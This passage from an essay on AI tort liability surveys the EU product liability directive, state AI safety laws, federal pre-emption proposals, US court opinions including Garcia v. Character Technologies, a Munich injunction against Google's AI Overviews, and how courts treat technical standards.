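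The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it is built into a machine or delivered over the internet. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers can be liable for defects caused by their own updates or by their failure to supply a necessary safety update. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, whereas the ALI's draft duty of care applies to anyone who "releases" a model.

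It also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This could help someone injured by an opaque system, but probably not the family in the skin-cancer example, because they could not show that poor training was a likely cause of the death.

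If an American state enacted rules like these, they would replace most of the ALI's work on whether software is a product and part of its work on causation. Courts would still have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a defect in software or merely bad content, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

The directive does not bind English courts. A similar Act in Britain would displace the taskforce's view on pure software, but not its much longer analysis of negligence. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based AI claims in 2025, which leaves negligence largely to each country's law.

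### Safety laws as evidence of care

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The states' attorneys general enforce these duties through civil penalties, and neither law gives injured people a new claim for damages.

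These laws leave the ALI's duty of reasonable care in place and supply evidence of what that duty requires. If a laboratory promises in its published framework to run a particular test before release and then skips it, a claimant can show the jury the promise. The framework may also help claimants against other developers, because it shows that a precaution is practical.

A claimant might go further and argue that breaking the statute is negligence in itself. American courts often accept this argument, but generally only if the statute was designed to prevent the kind of accident that happened. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a pedestrian with a broken hip would have trouble relying on it. A developer that complied could still be found negligent, since courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum standard.

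### A federal claim or a federal ban

Congress could affect the ALI's project more than any state could, because tort law is mostly state law and, under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this pre-emption.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Judges deciding those claims would start from the Act's wording instead of the ALI's. The bill would let states adopt stronger protections, so the ALI's text could still influence claims under state law.

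Other proposals would restrict the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove its own version from the same budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked officials to propose a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state's tort law by itself, so any federal override of that law would depend largely on the wording of an Act of Congress.

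The House version broadly spared general laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems. Under such wording, the ALI's opening principle, that ordinary tort law applies to AI, would probably survive. A special presumption of carelessness for malfunctioning models, like the one Ramakrishnan proposes, would be much more likely to be blocked, because a developer could argue that it is a state rule aimed at AI. A federal bar on holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models would go further. It could remove the duty to install a filter against bioweapon instructions, even though that duty comes from ordinary negligence law.

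## How courts have handled AI claims and outside standards so far

Courts have kept deciding AI cases while experts draft statements of the law and legislatures debate. To find out what those cases are about, Yu and Hutson collected US federal court opinions from a government database in April 2026 for *Visible to the Court* (2026). They found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559, the earliest from 2006.

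| Subject | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in the court process itself | 217 | 39% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15% |
| Data protection | 43 | 8% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 7% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3% |

The largest group of opinions has little to do with liability. In a typical case, a litigant filed documents that AI had written and the judge objected. Tort claims are mostly in the harmful conduct group, which has 38 opinions from two decades, about as many as the 40 cases William Prosser listed in support of section 402A.

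Few of the 38 cases would help the ALI's reporters much. In one, VoterLabs alleged that a consultancy had used its AI service without paying. In another, plaintiffs sued Uber over a more familiar kind of injury, alleging that its machine learning model had flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault and that Uber neither warned the passenger nor changed the driver. This claim is close to Mark Geistfeld's example of a company that can see danger developing and intervene, and a court can judge it without knowing how the model works.

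The count is rough. The researchers finalized their categories using small batches of cases, then had GPT-5 label the rest. Two people checked 50 of its labels, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But a random 50 would contain only three or four opinions on harmful conduct, so the check is weak evidence of accuracy in the category that matters most here. The search also missed opinions that used only words such as "algorithm" and left out state courts, which hear most injury claims and have final authority on tort law.

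Yu and Hutson report that judicial opinions involving AI have more than doubled since 2023, and that judges mostly decided them under existing law. This supports the premise of both expert projects. It is less clear whether the additional opinions answer the questions the experts are writing about, because many claims fail before a judge considers whether the AI did any harm. A contract may send the dispute to private arbitration, or a statute may protect the defendant. In *Force v. Facebook*, for example, victims of terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted content linked to the attackers. A federal appeals court held that the claims were barred by section 230, which shields online services from liability for what other people post, so it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks.

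The researchers also compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26 per cent of the incidents, but no category of opinions matched them. Some of that difference is expected, since a near miss can be an incident but seldom gives anyone a claim for damages.

### A chatbot app as a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app and died by suicide in 2024. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims continue. A judge at this stage assumes the claimant's facts are true and asks only whether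 they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective.

The judge began the products liability analysis with an ALI text, section 402A, which Florida's supreme court had adopted in 1976. Garcia therefore had to show a defective "product". Section 402A does not define that word, and its examples, which include a car, a water heater and a chair, gave little guidance on an app. In a footnote, the judge quoted the 1998 Restatement's definition, which covers tangible goods, and other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way.

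More recent support came from low in the court system. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product in a claim by someone whom a Lyft driver had hit. A 2024 recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr used similar reasoning, but the parties ended the case before the court adopted it. Both distinguished an app's design from the ideas it conveys. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did the same, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore pursue claims over missing age checks and chatbots designed to imitate human mannerisms.

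This distinction may exclude few claims. The judge accepted that conversations with the chatbots might ultimately have harmed the boy, but reasoned that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". The same is true of almost any harmful answer, since a different design would have prevented it. A careful lawyer could therefore describe most complaints about what a chatbot wrote as complaints about its design. Geistfeld objects that everything a model puts out is information, and on that view a defendant could also describe most design defects as content.

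The Lyft ruling also stretched the ALI's words. The trial court quoted the 1998 Restatement for the point that a tangible medium which delivers information is "clearly a product", a description that fits a printed map much better than an app. The ALI had left later courts to decide whether software is a product, and the Lyft court relied partly on this phrase about physical objects to answer that question. Its answer then helped persuade a federal judge.

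For negligence, the judge did not need the ALI because a 1992 Florida precedent imposes a duty on anyone whose activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The judge held that releasing the app to the public created such a risk, on Garcia's version of the facts, and that the defendants were in a position to control it. This is very close to the ALI draft's duty of care for anyone who "releases" a model. The draft seems to describe Florida law accurately on this point, though the ruling also suggests that judges can reach the same result without it.

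An appeal court is unlikely to review the Garcia ruling. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, cite reports from January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle that case and several related ones on undisclosed terms. The ruling will therefore probably remain only persuasive authority. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought such early wins might give claimants false hope, or might bring in enough lawsuits to overwhelm the AI industry. Settlements make it hard to find out which, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that they slow the development of precedent even as they push companies to change their products.

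Social media cases also raise the question of whether a platform is a product, and the judge in Garcia's case noted that courts had split on it. In 2023 a California state court considered Facebook more like a service. Later that year a federal court in California allowed product claims over particular features of several platforms, comparing each feature with tangible property. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. A verdict like this affects what similar cases settle for, but it does little to develop the law, because jurors give no reasons, their decision binds only the parties, and a finding of negligence doesn't resolve whether the platforms are products.

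### Google's summaries in a Munich court

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I granted an injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The summaries had wrongly described a publishing business as running subscription scams under changing names. Google must stop repeating the claims or pay up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

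For two decades, German courts had held search engines liable for listing other people's pages only after someone told them about an obvious infringement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews. An AI Overview combines its sources into a new text, and the one in this case made assertions that appeared on none of the pages it cited. Courts had spared search engines wider duties because the internet would be unusable without search engines, but users can manage without the summaries because they already have the links. The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked the summary. According to the editors' headnote to the official German text (LG München I, 2026), Google also could not use the protections in EU law for hosting services and search engines.

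The court asked why the older rule existed and whether that reason applied to the new technology. The ALI reporters did much the same when they compared a trained model with a ladder, but the court heard arguments from two sides in a case involving a real publisher with a damaged reputation.

The taskforce reached a similar view of companies' chatbots in its July statement, published about six weeks later. But the Munich ruling would not get the plumber her £9,000, because her claim for compensation requires proof of carelessness. The court ordered Google to stop, which does not require that proof.

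The injunction is interim, and Google said it would appeal, Security Management reported. Other German courts have been moving the same way. Vetrugno lists a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication, based on personality rights, and rulings in Frankfurt and Hamm based on competition law, and he sees convergence. Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's note on the Munich ruling and one from Berlin a few days later, more cautiously describes an "emerging debate". The courts agree more about who should be liable for the output than about the legal basis for that liability. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may rule on AI output well before the ALI finishes its text.

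### Technical standards in 107 cases

American judges have far more experience with technical standards, another kind of outside text. An engineering body might publish one on how stable a lifting platform must be or where a warning label should go. Hurwitz and Lu examined what happens when someone brings such a standard into a tort case, because AI companies increasingly hope that following standards will protect them from liability.

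They searched Westlaw with phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then read the results by hand and found 107 cases in which the standard mattered to the court's decision. They define standards broadly, to include regulations, company policies and ordinary industry practice as well as engineering documents. Their main finding is that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability.

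In a typical 2022 case against a Michigan electricity company, the court treated the national electrical code and the company's own internal standards as relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, but not as binding. The court gave much more weight to the company's breach of a government permit condition, because the permit had legal force. In a Georgia case the same year, the judge let jurors consider international machinery standards but would not tell them that a violation was automatically negligent.

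Courts also consider whom a standard is meant for. Several refused to use workplace safety rules against manufacturers because the rules apply to employers. An Ohio court excluded a standard on the safe use of hammers because jurors might have thought it legally bound the person using the hammer. This question will come up often with AI, because a standard written for the laboratory that trains a model may not make sense for a hospital that uses it.

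A standard's publication date also affects what it can prove. A Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. By this reasoning, a 2027 standard for testing delivery robots on wet ground would be poor evidence of what makers knew in 2026 but reasonable evidence that they could have run the test then.

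Nearly all the exceptions come from legislation. A Michigan statute generally protected makers of federally approved drugs from liability. Texas law presumes that a vehicle maker is not liable if the vehicle met federal safety standards, but a claimant can rebut this by showing that a standard was inadequate. Federal safety rules can also override a state claim that would require a different design.

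The survey is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a measure of outcomes. Hurwitz and Lu don't tally how the 107 cases came out, so no figure supports "almost never." They warn that their sample is not comprehensive and does not support categorical conclusions, yet they write in their abstract that tort law "consistently resists" treating standards as decisive. The sample also omits unreported decisions and settlements, in which compliance may have persuaded a claimant to give up.

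They disclosed using ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to draft the main parts of the article, which they then revised. At least one error remains in the article. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to combine two separate cases that the article cites elsewhere under their proper names. The error does not affect the main finding, which is consistent with a famous precedent, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In that case, a federal appeals court held that an industry's usual practice does not settle what reasonable care requires, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution.

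### Evidence of care and statements of law

Courts are unlikely to treat most of the ALI's AI principles as one factor among many, as they treat technical standards, because they use expert statements of law to decide different questions. A jury can use a standard on wet-ground testing to help decide whether this maker took reasonable care with this robot, while a judge can use a section of the ALI's principles to decide whether the maker owed the pedestrian a duty at all and what she has to prove.

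A standard cannot settle the jury's question, because the facts differ for each defendant. A maker could pass the wet-ground test and still be careless if it knew that its robots failed on ice. The judge's question is supposed to have the same answer for everyone, and once a court adopts an answer, it can last for decades. The judge in Garcia's case was still relying on section 402A 49 years after Florida adopted it. None of the standards in the survey gained that kind of authority without help from a legislature or regulator.

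Pennsylvania's product cases show how the legal rule a court adopts can determine whether jurors hear about outside standards. Under Section 4 of the ALI's 1998 Restatement, a product that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. A product that complies may still be defective, but the jury can take the compliance into account. Pennsylvania's supreme court has declined to follow that Restatement. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), it held that a manufacturer in a design case cannot use compliance with regulations or industry standards to show that its product was not defective, because such evidence "diverts attention from the product's attributes". A robot maker in such a case could therefore be barred from telling the jury that it had followed every existing AI standard.

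*Sullivan* also shows that part of the survey's finding applies to ALI sections. Hurwitz and Lu explain the treatment of standards partly by judges' unwillingness to let outsiders decide liability unless a law requires it. The same unwillingness can lead a court to reject an ALI section, even in a state as receptive to the ALI as Pennsylvania. A court may well refuse to adopt a section, but it will seldom adopt one and then treat it as only a factor.

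Some questions judges ask about standards are also worth asking about expert statements. In a Wisconsin case, the court noted evidence about who sat on the committee that developed a voluntary standard and whether its members represented a broad cross-section. A judge could ask the same about the ALI's 49 advisers.

The distinction is less clear when an expert statement applies the law to particular conduct. The taskforce thinks a professional who uses a new AI system from an untested provider without investigating it first would probably be negligent. This reads like advice on good practice, and an English judge would probably weigh it much as American courts weigh a standard. A similar passage from the ALI might have even less effect than a standard in an American trial. An expert witness can tell the jury about an engineering standard, but judges generally do not let witnesses tell jurors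 what the law is, so the jurors might never hear the ALI's view.

Technical standards do not help with some of the hardest questions. The family of the woman whose melanoma the AI tool missed could use a standard on training data to show that the company had been careless, but it would not help them prove that the carelessness caused her death. A better standard would not settle whether a court should compensate a lost chance of survival, because that is a question of law.
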